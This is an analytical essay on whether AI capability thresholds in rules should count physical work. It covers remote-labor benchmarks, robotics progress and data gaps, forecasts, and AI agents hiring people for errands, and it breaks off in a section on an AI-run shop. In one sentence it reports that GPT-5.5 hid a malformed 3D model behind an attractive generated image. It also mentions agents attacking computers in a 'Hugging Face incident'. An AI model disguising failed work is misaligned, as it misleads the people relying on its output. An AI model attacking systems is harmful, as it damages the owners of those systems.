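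When the Remote Labor Index came out in October 2025, the best agent completed 2.5% of its projects. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had the top score at 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 8.3% and GPT-5.5 completed 6.3%. The leaderboard on Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* page gives the same results. These scores predate GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. The top score rose more than sixfold in less than a year, so it has probably risen again.

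GPT-5.5 matched or beat professionals on 84.9% of the tasks in GDPval and 6.3% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index. Neither test includes physical labor, so robotics can't explain the difference. Project length probably doesn't explain it either. Professionals needed about 7 hours for the average GDPval task and about 29 for the average project in the index, but the Center for AI Safety found that models succeed about as often on long projects as on short ones. A likelier reason is the kind of work. GDPval's instructions supply the full context and mostly ask for documents, whereas many of the freelance projects require an agent to operate design software and notice when the result looks wrong. The index also leaves out most writing categories because AI could already do many of those projects, so the score is lower than it would be for remote freelance work as a whole.

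Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, point out that the tasks in both tests are well defined and fairly self-contained, so even very high scores would not mean that AI could take over a whole digital profession. A regulator who used either benchmark to check for "superhuman at most cognitive tasks" would be testing something narrower than the rule describes.

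### How much the exclusion changes the result

The earlier inequality covered a system that wins every cognitive task and no physical one. A real system is more likely to outperform people on a share c of the cognitive tasks and a share r of the physical ones. With p still standing for the physical share of all tasks, its overall share of wins is

W = (1 − p)c + pr.

The system meets an all-task threshold if W is at least θ, the share that the rule requires (previously s). A system that wins no physical tasks has r = 0, so it needs (1 − p)c ≥ θ. Rearranged, this gives

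p ≤ 1 − θ/c.

If the system wins every cognitive task, c is 1 and the formula reduces to the earlier one. With a threshold of half, physical tasks could then make up as much as 50% of the list. The limit falls to 37.5% if the system wins only 80% of cognitive tasks, and to about 17% if it wins 60%. If c is below θ, a system with no physical skill fails whatever p is, but it would also fail a cognitive-only threshold that required the same share of wins.

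The two benchmarks show how uncertain c is. If GPT-5.5's score on GDPval were the true share of cognitive tasks it wins, it could win half of all tasks with p as high as 41%. If its score on the Remote Labor Index were the true share, it would fall far short of half whatever the value of p. Using an AI judge adds another error. GPT-5.5's score on the index rose from 6.3% to 17.9% when the Center for AI Safety replaced its human evaluators with one.

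The best-known estimate of p comes from the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic. In *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?*, Dingel and Neiman (2020) found that people could do 37% of US jobs entirely at home. These jobs pay better than the rest and account for 46% of US wages. If they stand in for cognitive work, p is 0.63 when each job counts equally and 0.54 when jobs are weighted by wages.

A system that outperformed people at everything in the home-based jobs, and at nothing else, would pass a threshold of "most cognitive work", because it would outperform them at all the work counted as cognitive. It would fail a threshold of "most work", because those jobs make up only 37% of all jobs and 46% of wages. Under OpenAI's 2018 charter, which refers to "most economically valuable work", the system would not be an AGI if value means wages and the estimate is right.

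The same equation gives the share of physical tasks that the system would also have to win in order to pass:

| Required share of all work | Counting by jobs (p = 0.63) | Counting by wages (p = 0.54) |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 21% | 7% |
| 95% | 92% | 91% |

Whether a threshold counts physical tasks matters far more if it requires AI to outperform people at "virtually all" tasks than if it requires "most". With a threshold of 50%, counting physical work delays the trigger only until robots outperform people at about one in fourteen physical tasks, weighted by wages. With a threshold of 95%, it delays the trigger until robots outperform people at nearly all of them.

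These figures need a lot of caution because Dingel and Neiman classified whole occupations, not individual tasks. A nurse cannot work entirely from home, so nursing counts as physical, including the record-keeping and scheduling that nurses do. If remote tasks made up 21% of the work in jobs that people cannot do at home, the system in the example would outperform people at half of all work without doing anything physical. If work is measured by wages, 7% would be enough. The true figures seem quite likely to be higher, so "most work" may well be within reach of a system with no physical skill.

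Other errors could make the estimate too high. Dingel and Neiman regard 37% as an upper bound on the share of jobs that people could plausibly do entirely from home, according to Chicago Booth's *Does Hybrid Work, Work?*. When they applied their classification to 85 other countries, they found that this share was smaller in lower-income economies. A system might therefore outperform people at most work in the United States but not worldwide, and an international treaty that said "most work" would have to specify whose work it meant.

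Whether a job can be done from home is also only a rough measure of whether it is cognitive. Trial lawyers do mostly mental work but have to be in court, while a crane operator can do physical work from home if the crane has cameras and a network connection. This means that p measured this way falls as teleoperation spreads.

A share of wages also doesn't equal a share of output. In a column for CEPR, a European network of economists, Dingel and Neiman warn that jobs done at home and jobs done elsewhere are likely to depend on each other. An architect's drawings are worth little if nobody lays the bricks. The equation shows when a system crosses a legal threshold, but not how much of the economy would run without people.

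### Does some thinking need a body?

All of this assumes that a system could master the cognitive tasks without a body. Some philosophers and roboticists have long doubted that. If they are right, a system without a body would never cross even a cognitive-only threshold.

In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that people get through the day using skills and a sense of what matters in a situation, rather than by applying rules to facts. Both come from having a body with needs and moving it around a familiar world. He argued that programmers could not write this background down, because any list of rules would need further rules about when to apply them.

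Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reached a similar position by building machines. In papers such as "Elephants Don't Play Chess" (1990), he argued that an intelligent system must ground its knowledge in the physical world through sensing and acting. He based this partly on evolution. Animals took hundreds of millions of years to become good at moving and perceiving, while language and expert reasoning appeared very recently, so the recent abilities are probably fairly simple once the older ones are in place. On this view, researchers should have started with perception and movement rather than chess and logic.

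In *Embodiment and the Inner Life* (2010), Murray Shanahan describes thinking as a kind of inner rehearsal, in which a brain runs through possible actions and their consequences without carrying them out. An animal that has handled containers knows that tipping one over spills its contents, and people may use the same knowledge when they reason about a leaking budget. If so, a mind that had never handled anything would lack the knowledge that common sense draws on.

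These arguments support claims of different strength. The strongest is that high-level intelligence is impossible without a body. A weaker claim is that a mind needs a body to learn but not afterward, and the weakest is that only particular cognitive tasks depend on bodily experience. Evidence from 2026 counts heavily against the strongest claim. OpenAI's September announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems. The model also helped to prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers lie within 186 of each other, down from the previous best bound of 240, and it improved a result on unusually large gaps between primes that had stood for more than 80 years. If abstract reasoning needed a lifetime of handling objects, a language model should not have been able to achieve these results.

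A defender of Dreyfus could reply that mathematics is the easiest subject for a machine without a body, because it has explicit rules. ARC-AGI-3 is a better test of that reply, since it puts a system into unfamiliar interactive environments where it has to work out what to do as it goes along. OpenAI reports a score of 99.9%, and the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, found that the model used its actions more efficiently than the human baseline on 96% of levels. The environments are much simpler than a kitchen, but handling a new situation without being given the rules is close to what Dreyfus thought computers couldn't do.

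It is less clear that these results refute Brooks. An AI agent that uses a computer takes a screenshot, clicks, and takes another screenshot to see what happened. This is a loop of sensing and acting, even though the agent moves no physical objects. Brooks may have been right that intelligence benefits from interacting with a world that responds, but wrong that this world has to be physical. Language models also learn from text written by people who have bodies, so they may have learned secondhand what Shanahan thinks animals learn directly. Where an ability came from doesn't matter for a threshold, which measures only whether the system outperforms people.

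The weakest claim, that some cognitive tasks depend on bodily experience, has held up better. Such tasks would probably involve shape, space and timing, which AI agents have handled poorly. In the early Remote Labor Index results, about 15% of failed projects had inconsistencies, and Scale Labs gives the example of a house whose design changed from one 3D view to the next. In July 2026 the Center for AI Safety still listed transcribing music and testing a real-time video game among the jobs that AI could not do, though a skilled professional finishes them quickly. In one project GPT-5.5 produced a malformed 3D model of a bathroom and masked it with an attractive picture from an image generator.

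These failures could come from a shortage of training data or from awkward software as easily as from the lack of a body. Some of them are disappearing even though the models still have no bodies. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 95.9% on BenchCAD, a benchmark of computer-aided design, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 83.3%. This progress suggests that more training on images and 3D models can replace at least some of what people learn by handling things.

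A few cognitive tasks are harder to separate from the body because they depend on taste, smell or touch. Judging a wine is expert mental work that takes almost no physical skill, but it requires tasting and smelling the wine. A doctor who feels an abdomen for swelling is making a diagnosis based on touch. Under a threshold of "most cognitive tasks", nobody has to decide whether these tasks count. Under the Future of Life Institute's wording, "essentially all cognitive tasks", a developer facing a prohibition would have some reason to argue that they do. A drafter could prevent this argument by stating that the system receives the same written, visual and audio information as the human experts it is compared with.

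## Why do robots lag behind language models, and by how much?

Counting physical tasks would delay a halt only for as long as robots lag behind language models. The length of that lag depends partly on its cause. For example, a company can fix a shortage of training data fairly quickly by paying for more, but giving robots a sense of touch might take years of work on new hardware.

### Moravec's paradox

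The best-known explanation is evolutionary. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that it was "comparatively easy to make computers exhibit adult level performance on intelligence tests" or at checkers, but difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's ability to perceive and move. Most people find it easier to pick up a checker than to win at checkers, but the reverse was true for computers. Researchers call this Moravec's paradox.

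Moravec explained it with much the same evolutionary argument that Brooks made two years later. He estimated that perception and movement are about a billion years old and abstract thought perhaps less than 100,000. The older abilities work unconsciously, so people don't notice how difficult they are. Moravec called abstract thought "the thinnest veneer of human thought" and believed it works only because much older knowledge supports it. In his view, abstract thought seems harder than it is because people are still bad at it.

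Even if Moravec was right about the brain, his explanation doesn't show how long engineers will need. Natural selection produces skills slowly, and training a neural network is much faster if the right examples are available.

### Training data, touch, hardware and mistakes

Robots have mostly lacked the right training examples. Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025), an essay by a startup that trains AI models for robots, treats the paradox mainly as a problem of missing data. Nobody posts instructions online for how to move an arm to clean a greasy pan, because everyone already knows how and nobody could put it into words. A model that learns from the web can therefore learn what a greasy pan is without learning how to scrub one.

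Most robot models now follow a design called a vision-language-action model, which Google introduced in July 2023 with RT-2. Lee (2026) describes it in *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*. Google took a language model that could also interpret images and trained it further on examples of robot movements. The model receives a picture from the robot's camera and an instruction, such as moving a Coke can to a photograph of Taylor Swift. It outputs a short row of numbers that specify the gripper's position, its angle and how far to open it. The arm moves a few inches, the camera takes a new picture, and the cycle repeats, perhaps dozens of times. RT-2 got the can to the right photograph although its robot data contained nothing about Swift, because it had learned what she looked like from the web.

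Knowledge of how to move an arm was much more expensive. Google built three test kitchens, bought 13 robots and had workers teleoperate them through more than 130,000 tasks over 17 months. Each robot averaged only about 20 tasks a day.

In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”* (2025), Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, measures the shortage in years. He estimates how long a person would need to get through all the words and images that large vision-language models learn from. According to the abstract of a talk at NYU, it would take on the order of 100,000 years.

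Robot datasets have since grown a great deal, but they are still small by this measure. *Gen1.5模型带来重要进展* (Li, 2026) reports that the robotics company Generalist had more than 500,000 hours of physical data by April 2026. That is about 57 years, so Goldberg's figure for language models is roughly 1,750 times larger. Yao Maoqing, an executive at the Chinese robot maker AgiBot, thinks the gap may be 10,000-fold or more. In *机器人“ChatGPT时刻”最快两年！*, 董 reports from a forum in Shanghai in July 2026 that Yao expects the industry to need about 100 million hours of data for a robot that works out of the box, understands open-ended instructions and completes common tasks 70% to 80% of the time.

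A hundred million hours may be within reach. Figure, which makes humanoid robots, has a dataset called Index that records people doing physical activities. 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, a report from Tencent's technology news service, says that Index grows by about 35 minutes of recordings every second. At that rate, Figure would reach 100 million hours in about five and a half years, and Goldberg's 100,000 years in about 48. Neither number is a forecast, since Figure could speed up its collection, and an hour of watching a person may be less useful to a robot than an hour of controlling its own arm.

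Goldberg doubts that collecting data will be enough on its own. According to The Robot Report, he thinks the data gap will keep robots from gaining real-world skills as quickly as chatbots became fluent. He would rather use conventional engineering to make robots good enough for paid work, then collect data while they do it. Others think the field is collecting the wrong kind of data. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarizing an article in MIT Technology Review, quotes Jonathan Hurst of Agility Robotics, who calls the idea that more data will solve the problem fundamentally flawed.

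One reason for that doubt is touch. When someone opens a bottle, they feel the cap resist, but a video shows only where their hand went. Scott Kuindersma, who spent many years at the robot maker Boston Dynamics, argues in Quanta Magazine's *Why Do Humanoid Robots Still Struggle With the Small Stuff?* (2026) that videos and human demonstrations lack many of the signals a robot needs to control force intelligently. Engineers have known for more than 40 years how to make a robot arm press gently on a whiteboard. They program it to behave as if it had a spring, soft toward the board and stiff along its surface. But they need to know a lot about the robot and the task beforehand, so the method doesn't carry over to a kitchen full of unfamiliar objects.

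Most current models learn to move between positions instead. Pulkit Agrawal, who studies robot learning at MIT, says this works if the robot moves slowly, much as a driver could nudge a chair into place with a car. At human speed, a stiff, heavy arm that makes a small error can break what it touches.

Cameras replace touch better than many roboticists expected. Benjie Holson, who designs test tasks for household robots, thought that turning a key and spreading peanut butter would require force sensors. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, he says Physical Intelligence's robots did both by sight. A camera on the wrist records the rubber fingers bending and the knife denting the bread, and the model infers the force from that. Kuindersma still thinks that no useful autonomous humanoid will rely on position alone. Both could be right if sight is good enough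 for slow work in a familiar setting but not for fast work anywhere.

Russ Tedrake, another MIT roboticist, argues that the hardware is not the problem, because a robot becomes "incredibly capable" when a person teleoperates it. The person improves only the control, so most of the weakness must lie in the software. If he is right, the lag could shrink abruptly, because a software update would improve robots that companies have already built.

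Hardware does explain a small part of the lag. Physical Intelligence's robot couldn't turn a dress shirt the right way out because its gripper was too wide for the sleeve. Black (2026), in *These Humanoid Robots Will Bring Clarity to All the Hype*, reports that Agility's newest robots charge faster and run longer than earlier ones, but that their relatively high cost still discourages buyers. A high price slows adoption but wouldn't stop a robot from passing a test of ability.

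Robots' mistakes also do more damage. A language model can attempt a programming problem thousands of times and use only computing time, but a robot that drops a pan may damage the pan, the floor or itself. Yao counts this among the main obstacles to learning by trial and error. Simulation has largely solved the problem for walking, since a simulated robot can fall a million times without damage. It has helped less with manipulation, because contact between a hand and an object is harder to simulate accurately than walking.

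### Is the paradox true?

Narayanan (2026), in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, argues that the paradox is neither true nor useful. Arvind Narayanan is a Princeton computer scientist who expects AI to change society gradually, as earlier technologies did. He points out that nobody has tested the paradox, although testing it would be simple in principle. A researcher would rate how hard each task in a sample is for people and for AI, then check whether the tasks that are hard for people are easy for AI.

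The outcome would depend on which tasks were sampled. Many are easy for both people and machines, such as measuring the brightness of an image or playing tic-tac-toe, and programmers solve them routinely. Many others are hard for both, such as predicting stock prices or reading undeciphered scripts, and attract little serious research. AI researchers concentrate on tasks that are easy for one and hard for the other. Soccer is a good test of progress because it is easy for people and hard for machines, and web search makes a good product because the reverse is true. Among tasks like these, difficulty for people and difficulty for machines will appear inversely related, even if they aren't inversely related in general. Narayanan concludes that the paradox describes what researchers find worth working on and can't be used to predict what AI will do next.

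Narayanan is equally skeptical of the evolutionary explanation. When Moravec called reasoning easy, he was thinking of programs such as STRIPS, a 1970s system that could plan how to stack blocks. Such programs did well in closed domains with fixed rules but failed in messier ones, where reasoning requires common sense. Common sense is supposed to be hard for machines, so reasoning wasn't easy either. Narayanan suspects that there may be no separate skill of abstract reasoning that a machine could learn without the older abilities it depends on.

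He thinks the paradox has made people too alarmed about superhuman reasoning, which he calls a myth, and too relaxed about robots. Computer vision was a standard example of something easy for people and hard for machines until around 2012, when neural networks suddenly became much better at recognizing objects. The main scientific ideas had existed since the 1980s, before Moravec published his book, but researchers still needed to run them on graphics chips. Nobody can rule out a similar jump in robotics.

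Narayanan is right that the paradox hasn't been established as a general law, but a drafter deciding whether to count physical tasks needs only the much narrower claim that, among the jobs people actually do, machines are worse at manipulation than at desk work. The tests of 2026 support that claim. His objection about the choice of tasks doesn't affect it, because any fair sample of human work would include nursing and plumbing, while very few people are paid to decipher lost scripts.

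The warning about false comfort has held up well. The breakthrough in computer vision also needed ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labeled photographs. Physical Intelligence and Figure are now trying to build roughly the same thing for movement. If scarce data is the main obstacle, robots could improve as suddenly as computer vision did.

His doubts about reasoning have held up less well. In January 2026 he considered AI reasoning that could replace human experts in law or scientific research "very much unsolved". That is hard to maintain after the new theorems about prime numbers and the later GDPval scores, and superhuman reasoning now exists in mathematics. He could fairly reply that mathematics is a closed domain and point to the much lower scores on the Remote Labor Index. His earlier suggestion that AI improves fastest where it gets quick and accurate feedback on its answers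 fits the results better. It may also explain part of the robots' lag, because a robot folding towels has to work for several minutes before anyone can tell it whether it succeeded.

Finally, Narayanan argues that capability forecasts matter less than people think because society adopts new technology slowly. Factories took 40 years to replace steam with electricity, and Waymo started testing its cars on public roads more than 15 years ago. This is a reasonable point about jobs but less reassuring about the dangers that a halt is meant to prevent. The agents in the Hugging Face incident, for example, could attack computers without anyone adopting them first.

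### What robots could do in early 2026

The most careful survey of robot abilities comes from Epoch AI. Rivière and Denain (2026), in *Where Autonomy Works*, assessed 14 tasks in industry, homes and navigation. For each task they took whichever robot did best, whatever its shape, and reviewed the evidence on its reliability, speed, cost and transfer, meaning its ability to handle objects, places or tasks it was not trained on. They considered only robots that act without human control. This excludes most industrial robots, which repeat scripted movements or have a human operator. They then placed each task in one of five categories of readiness:

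| Category | What robots have shown | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Early research stage | Only fragments of the task | Assembling IKEA furniture; cooking simple meals |
| Significant limits in lab | Individual skills, under severe constraints | Connecting cables inside a PC; inserting small objects; watering plants; cleaning a kitchen; taking out the trash |
| Validated in lab | Most of the required skills, with reasonable reliability in controlled settings | Sorting packages; folding basic laundry; tidying a bedroom |
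| Pilot deployment | Real use in a limited area or role | Transporting a person through a building; delivering food |
| Production deployment | Commercial use with proven economic value | Picking and placing varied items; maneuvering underwater |

All three navigation tasks are in the top two categories, but only one of the other 11 is. Rivière and Denain say this is because small errors matter less in navigation. A robot can be 10 cm off course when crossing a room, but not when reaching for a glass.

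Warehouse picking is the only manipulation task that robots perform commercially. Amazon's Vulcan, a fixed robotic arm, moves items as varied as books and bags of candy at close to human speed, and alerts a person in the rare cases where it gets stuck. Roboticists told Rivière and Denain that reliability in such warehouses is above 99% and may reach 99.9%. Amazon can arrange the building around the arm and keep people out of its way, but families would not do the same for a robot in their kitchen.

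Furniture assembly shows how far behind robots can be. The task is to build something like an IKEA dressing table within four times the time an average person takes, without having trained on that design. The closest attempt used a robot at Berkeley that held planks in place while a person put in all the screws. It could handle only one type of plank, and the last plank had special handles for it to grip. No robot could build a bookcase, though AI models can already find many of the mistakes in a half-built one.

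Robots were typically 3 to 10 times slower than people. Rivière and Denain don't regard this as the main obstacle, partly because a robot can work 20 hours a day. But a robot working 20 hours matches a person's eight-hour shift only if it is no more than 2.5 times slower, so longer hours don't fully make up for the gap. Their other example, a robot that folds the laundry while its owner is at work, is more convincing because that robot can take all afternoon.

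They identify transfer as the main bottleneck and advise readers not to assume that a robot could repeat a task elsewhere, since most demonstrations show a robot that has practiced one task in one setting. In laundry, for example, a robot from the company DYNA folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours with a success rate of 99.4%, but napkins are all much alike. Physical Intelligence reported 95% success on T-shirts and shorts and 75% on harder items such as jeans. Its model could also fold 50 unfamiliar items in an unfamiliar home, which is why laundry ranks higher than most housework.

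Rivière and Denain chose the 14 tasks partly because companies had published enough demonstrations to judge, so the tasks are not a random sample of physical work and the survey probably overstates robots' abilities. It can't be used to estimate r, the share of physical tasks on which a system outperforms people, though r is clearly very low for work with the hands. It may be higher for driving. Narayanan considers self-driving cars already much safer than human drivers, and thousands of autonomous trucks haul material in remote mines. Under the rough wage figures used earlier, a system that dominated desk work would need to outperform people on only about 7% of physical work to pass a threshold of "most work". Driving, hauling and warehouse picking might provide much of that before robots can do household tasks such as cooking.

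### The Robot Olympics

Holson published a set of 15 challenges for humanoid robots in September 2025, with bronze, silver and gold tasks in each of five events. He chose household chores because he thought dancing robots gave a misleading impression of progress. He expected robots to complete a few bronze tasks within a month or two and the hardest tasks to take a year or more. Physical Intelligence completed 11 of the 15 within about three months.

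The company used one general robot model and fine-tuned it for each task, which means that it trained the model a little further on examples of that task. Most tasks needed less than nine hours of examples. In three events its robots managed the gold task:

- going through a self-closing door with a lever handle
- picking up a key and using it in a lock
- cleaning a greasy pan with a sponge and water

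In the other two, they took silver by turning a sock inside out and using a dog poop bag. The remaining gold tasks were physically impossible for the gripper. The robot did peel an orange with a metal tool, but the tool was against the rules.

Averaged over the tasks, the robots succeeded in 52% of attempts and got 72% of the way through. The company also fine-tuned an ordinary vision-language model on the same tasks, without the earlier robot training. That model never succeeded and got 9% of the way on average. This supports the view that data is the bottleneck, because the model had learned plenty about the world from text and pictures but made little progress on the tasks without the earlier robot training.

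A robot that fails half the time is not much use for unlocking a door, and these robots had practiced each task they attempted. Holson warned that the same robot might fail if the table, lighting or sock were different, and that each step toward generality seems to take about ten times as much data. Even so, he shortened his estimate for the arrival of useful home robots from at least 15 years to at least six.

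### What changed in the second half of 2026

Transfer has improved the most. Figure tested its Helix 2.5 model in 30 unfamiliar homes, as mentioned at the start, to measure transfer. 爱范儿's *机器人首次“空手闯进”30个陌生家庭，进门就干活* (2026) reports 237 successes in 420 trials. A trial counted as a failure if a person had to step in even once for safety. The robots had practiced all three chores (towels, beds and tidying a living room) elsewhere, so the test measured transfer to new homes and objects but not to new tasks.

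For comparison, Figure trained a second model with the same design on the same examples of the three chores, but without first training it on Index. That model succeeded in 9% of trials. Since everything else was equal, the recordings of human behavior seem to account for the rise to 56%. Unlike RT-2, Helix 2.5 didn't start from a language model, so its improvement came from recordings of human movement rather than from text. The experiment is the strongest evidence so far that robots lag mainly because they lack data, though outside researchers haven't repeated it.

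It also shows how much reliability is still missing. If a task has n steps, and the robot succeeds at each with probability q and can't recover from a failure, it completes the whole task with probability

P = qⁿ.

Tidying the living room meant putting away 13 to 15 toys. With 14 toys, a robot that handled each one correctly 96% of the time would finish the job in about 56% of trials. To finish it in 99% of trials, the robot would have to handle each toy correctly 99.93% of the time, cutting its error rate by a factor of more than 50. This calculation is slightly too pessimistic, because the robot can sometimes try again. 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026) describes it missing an object and then reaching for it from another angle. The robot took more than five minutes to fold four towels, according to the same report.

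Other companies have made progress on new tasks and new robot bodies. In August 2026 Generalist showed that its GEN-1.5 model could attempt a new task after a single demonstration lasting 3 to 12 seconds, without further training. Researchers had taught a robot to sweep blocks into a bowl with a brush. When they replaced the brush with a banana, it swept with that instead, and when they gave it a dustpan, it pushed the blocks onto the pan and tipped them into the bowl. Generalist says that such a short demonstration mostly brings out a skill the model almost has already. Physical Intelligence's π0.7 model folded clothes with a pair of industrial arms, although it had learned folding only from demonstrations on much smaller hardware, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Physical Intelligence* (2026). *Media Monitor* reports that the same model nearly loaded a sweet potato into an air fryer, which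 it had never been trained to do.

Precision is improving too. In *Flex-π*, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict a scene's three-dimensional shape as well as its appearance. On delicate two-armed tasks, it did up to six times better than the strongest earlier models.

Commercial use has spread, but robots still have to be trained for each task. In October Physical Intelligence began to offer its models to other companies over the internet. Its *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) describes a wheel loader in Utah that fills a dump truck with nobody in the cab, and a robot that, after four days of work by its makers, smooths parts for its own assembly. For each job, the customer collects demonstrations, fine-tunes the model, watches it fail and collects more. AgiBot reports a success rate of 99.99% on an electronics production line, which, like Amazon's warehouses,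 changes very little from day to day.

So the ranking in Epoch AI's survey probably still holds, though tidying and laundry are closer to real use than they were in February. Robots have become much better at entering an unfamiliar room and starting work, but they are still slow there and fail too often for anyone to rely on them. *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026) took the 88% rate from Stanford's AI Index in April. The robotics company Figure had a failure rate of 44% in September, but the tests differ, so the gap between the two rates doesn't measure progress.

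### How many years behind?

People in the industry often measure the lag by comparing robots with language model milestones, but they disagree about which ones robots have reached. Lee puts robotics' "GPT-3 moment" at the release of RT-2 in 2023, three years after GPT-3. Li's article describes physical AI as only approaching that moment in August 2026, which would make the lag about six years. At the forum in Shanghai, several speakers expected a "ChatGPT moment" for robots in two to five years, which would be roughly six to nine years after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

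Another estimate comes from two questions on the forecasting site Metaculus, where forecasters predict when developers will announce the first "general AI system" and the first "weakly general" one. To qualify as general, a single system must, among other things, assemble a complex model car from written instructions. A weakly general system needs no physical skill. In July 2026 the median forecasts were 8 November 2030 for the general system and 3 September 2027 for the weakly general one, a difference of three years and two months. More than 1,700 forecasters had answered each question.

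Both dates have been moving closer. The general question had a median of April 2033 in a copy the Longterm Wiki saved on 26 February 2026, and September 2032 in another copy from 15 March. The median moved almost two and a half years earlier in about five months. An earlier reading of the weaker question on Metaculus was June 2028.

The three-year difference is only a rough guide to the lag in robotics, because the questions differ in other ways. The general system must also pass a two-hour conversation test against judges trying to expose it, and do well on broad exams and programming problems. The weaker system faces an easier conversation test, a language puzzle, a school mathematics exam and an old Atari game, which it must learn from less than 100 hours of play. A laboratory might have a model that could do all this but never test it on the game, which would delay the weaker system's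 date for reasons unrelated to ability. The forecasts are also very uncertain, and their ranges overlap. The weaker system's range runs to November 2029, and the general system's begins in March 2028.

The model car is also a much easier test than an all-task threshold. Forecasters can assume somebody provides suitable robot arms, and the system only has to build the car satisfactorily, not better than every human model-maker. A robot could do that and still be very bad at nursing or roofing. If the threshold were outperforming people at 95% of all work, including physical work, AI might not reach it until long after it could build the car.

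## Can an AI without a body get physical work done by people and machines?

An AI system that can't assemble a bookcase may still be able to get one assembled by paying a handyman, persuading the owner to do it, or sending commands to a robot. These are all delegated physical work, meaning physical work that people or machines carry out on an AI system's instructions. If delegation works well, a poor score on physical tasks is weak evidence of what a system can get done. The evidence on delegation comes from websites where software can hire people, shops that AI agents run, trials with novices, and robotic laboratories. It ranges from careful research to material that is close to advertising.

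### The steps of delegation

The system first plans the job. For the bookcase, it has to work out that somebody must collect the box, carry it upstairs and put the parts together in the right order. It then recruits a person by offering money or some other reason to help, and tells them what to do. When the person reports that the job is finished, the system checks the result, usually from a photograph. If a shelf is upside down, it explains the mistake or hires someone else.

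Each step can fail. A plan can miss something that anyone in the building would notice, such as a staircase too narrow for the box. Nobody may want the job at the price offered, or the person who accepts it may not turn up. Written instructions tend to leave out what people learn by doing the work, such as how far to tighten a screw before the chipboard splits. The photograph may show a different bookcase. A correction may come too late, after the board has already split.

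Good checking can make up for a lot of bad work. Suppose a worker gets the job right with probability q, and the system spots a bad job with probability d and never rejects a good one. It keeps hiring new people until it accepts a result. The probability that the accepted job is a good one is then

P = q / (1 − (1 − q)d).

If half of all workers get the job right and the system doesn't check, P is 50%. If the system spots 90% of the failures and hires again after each one it spots, P rises to 91%, and it pays for an average of 1.8 attempts. A system with some money and reliable cameras could therefore get dependable results even when many workers fail. But this works only if a failed attempt does little damage, which rules out jobs like surgery, and if the next worker has a fresh chance of success, which isn't the case when the instructions are wrong.

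When a machine does the work, the system doesn't have to persuade anyone to do it, but the machine's owner still has to let the system use it. The other steps are the same.

### Websites where software hires people

RentAHuman opened in February 2026 as a marketplace where AI agents could hire people for errands. An agent can post a paid task through an interface built for software, and the site holds the money until the work is done. Within two weeks, the site reported 4.8 million visits and 539,000 registered workers. Those figures show that many people were curious or wanted paid work, but they don't show that AI agents were employing them.

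In *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) analyzed the 303 listings that were publicly visible on 20 February. They traced 99 of these, or 32.7%, to the channels for software. People can use the same channels to post in bulk, so some of the 99 may have had no AI agent behind them. The count may also miss some automated listings, because a program can operate the ordinary website through a browser. One account connected as an AI agent asked for an urgent delivery, the kind of errand the site advertises. Workers had almost no way of knowing who was hiring them, because the site labeled 300 of the 303 posters as human, including every one that used a software channel.

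There is much less evidence of finished work. Only 37 listings had the status "completed", and 35 of those showed no places filled by workers. Mehta and Deshkumar write that 97.4% of listings were filled or partly filled, but this contradicts their own status counts, which show 168 still open and 50 cancelled. One of the two researchers applied for a simple social media task on the site, did it and sent a screenshot as proof, but nobody accepted the application or paid.

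The median listing offered $25 per worker and attracted 29 applications, so the problem was not a lack of applicants. But much of the work was trivial, and some of it publicized the idea of AI employers. Blaze Media's *AI bots are hiring humans now* (2026), an opinion column, describes an offer of $100 for a photograph of someone holding a sign stating that an AI had paid for it. The hiring site's founder used that listing for marketing.

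A later audit, *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026), looked more closely at physical work. Two people independently read every listing that searches returned on 31 May, and a third settled disagreements. Of the 779 listings left after removing advertisements and other posts that offered no task, 48.5% required physical action. Only 72 had labels naming an agent or bot as the requester, and these came from 20 displayed names. Of those 72, 54 (75%) required physical action, compared with 44.7% of the listings with a human label.

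That is the pattern one would expect if AI agents were paying people for what they can't do themselves. YeckehZaare treats this explanation only as a hypothesis, because nobody verified the labels and 30 of the 72 listings were for one kind of work, research fieldwork. More than half of all 779 listings were already cancelled, and the audit couldn't show whether anyone did the work in the rest.

YeckehZaare found that requesters tried to check work they couldn't see by asking for a photograph in 37.1% of listings, a video in 26.6% and proof of the worker's identity in 30.9%. Some also wanted the worker to remain available for later checks. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of AI agents, points out that marketplaces will have to authenticate such evidence without invasive surveillance of workers. A faked photograph is a particular problem for an agent that can't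 see the result any other way.

RentAHuman's rivals have very few listings. In May, YeckehZaare found one on Human Pages and none on GoHireHumans. By August, Human Pages had no open listings and GoHireHumans had four. RentAHuman shows that software can advertise an errand and find people who want to do it, but it provides very little evidence that AI agents are getting much physical work done this way. However, an agent can also use the same job boards as any other employer.

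### Shops with an AI manager

Anthropic tested most of the steps of delegation in its own office. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the first phase, in which an agent named Claudius, based on the model Claude Sonnet 3.7, ran a small shop for about a month. The shop was a small fridge and some baskets of goods, and Claudius chose the stock, set prices and answered customers. Employees of Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI safety, restocked and inspected the shop for an hourly fee when Claudius emailed them. Claudius therefore never had to find a worker or persuade one to help.

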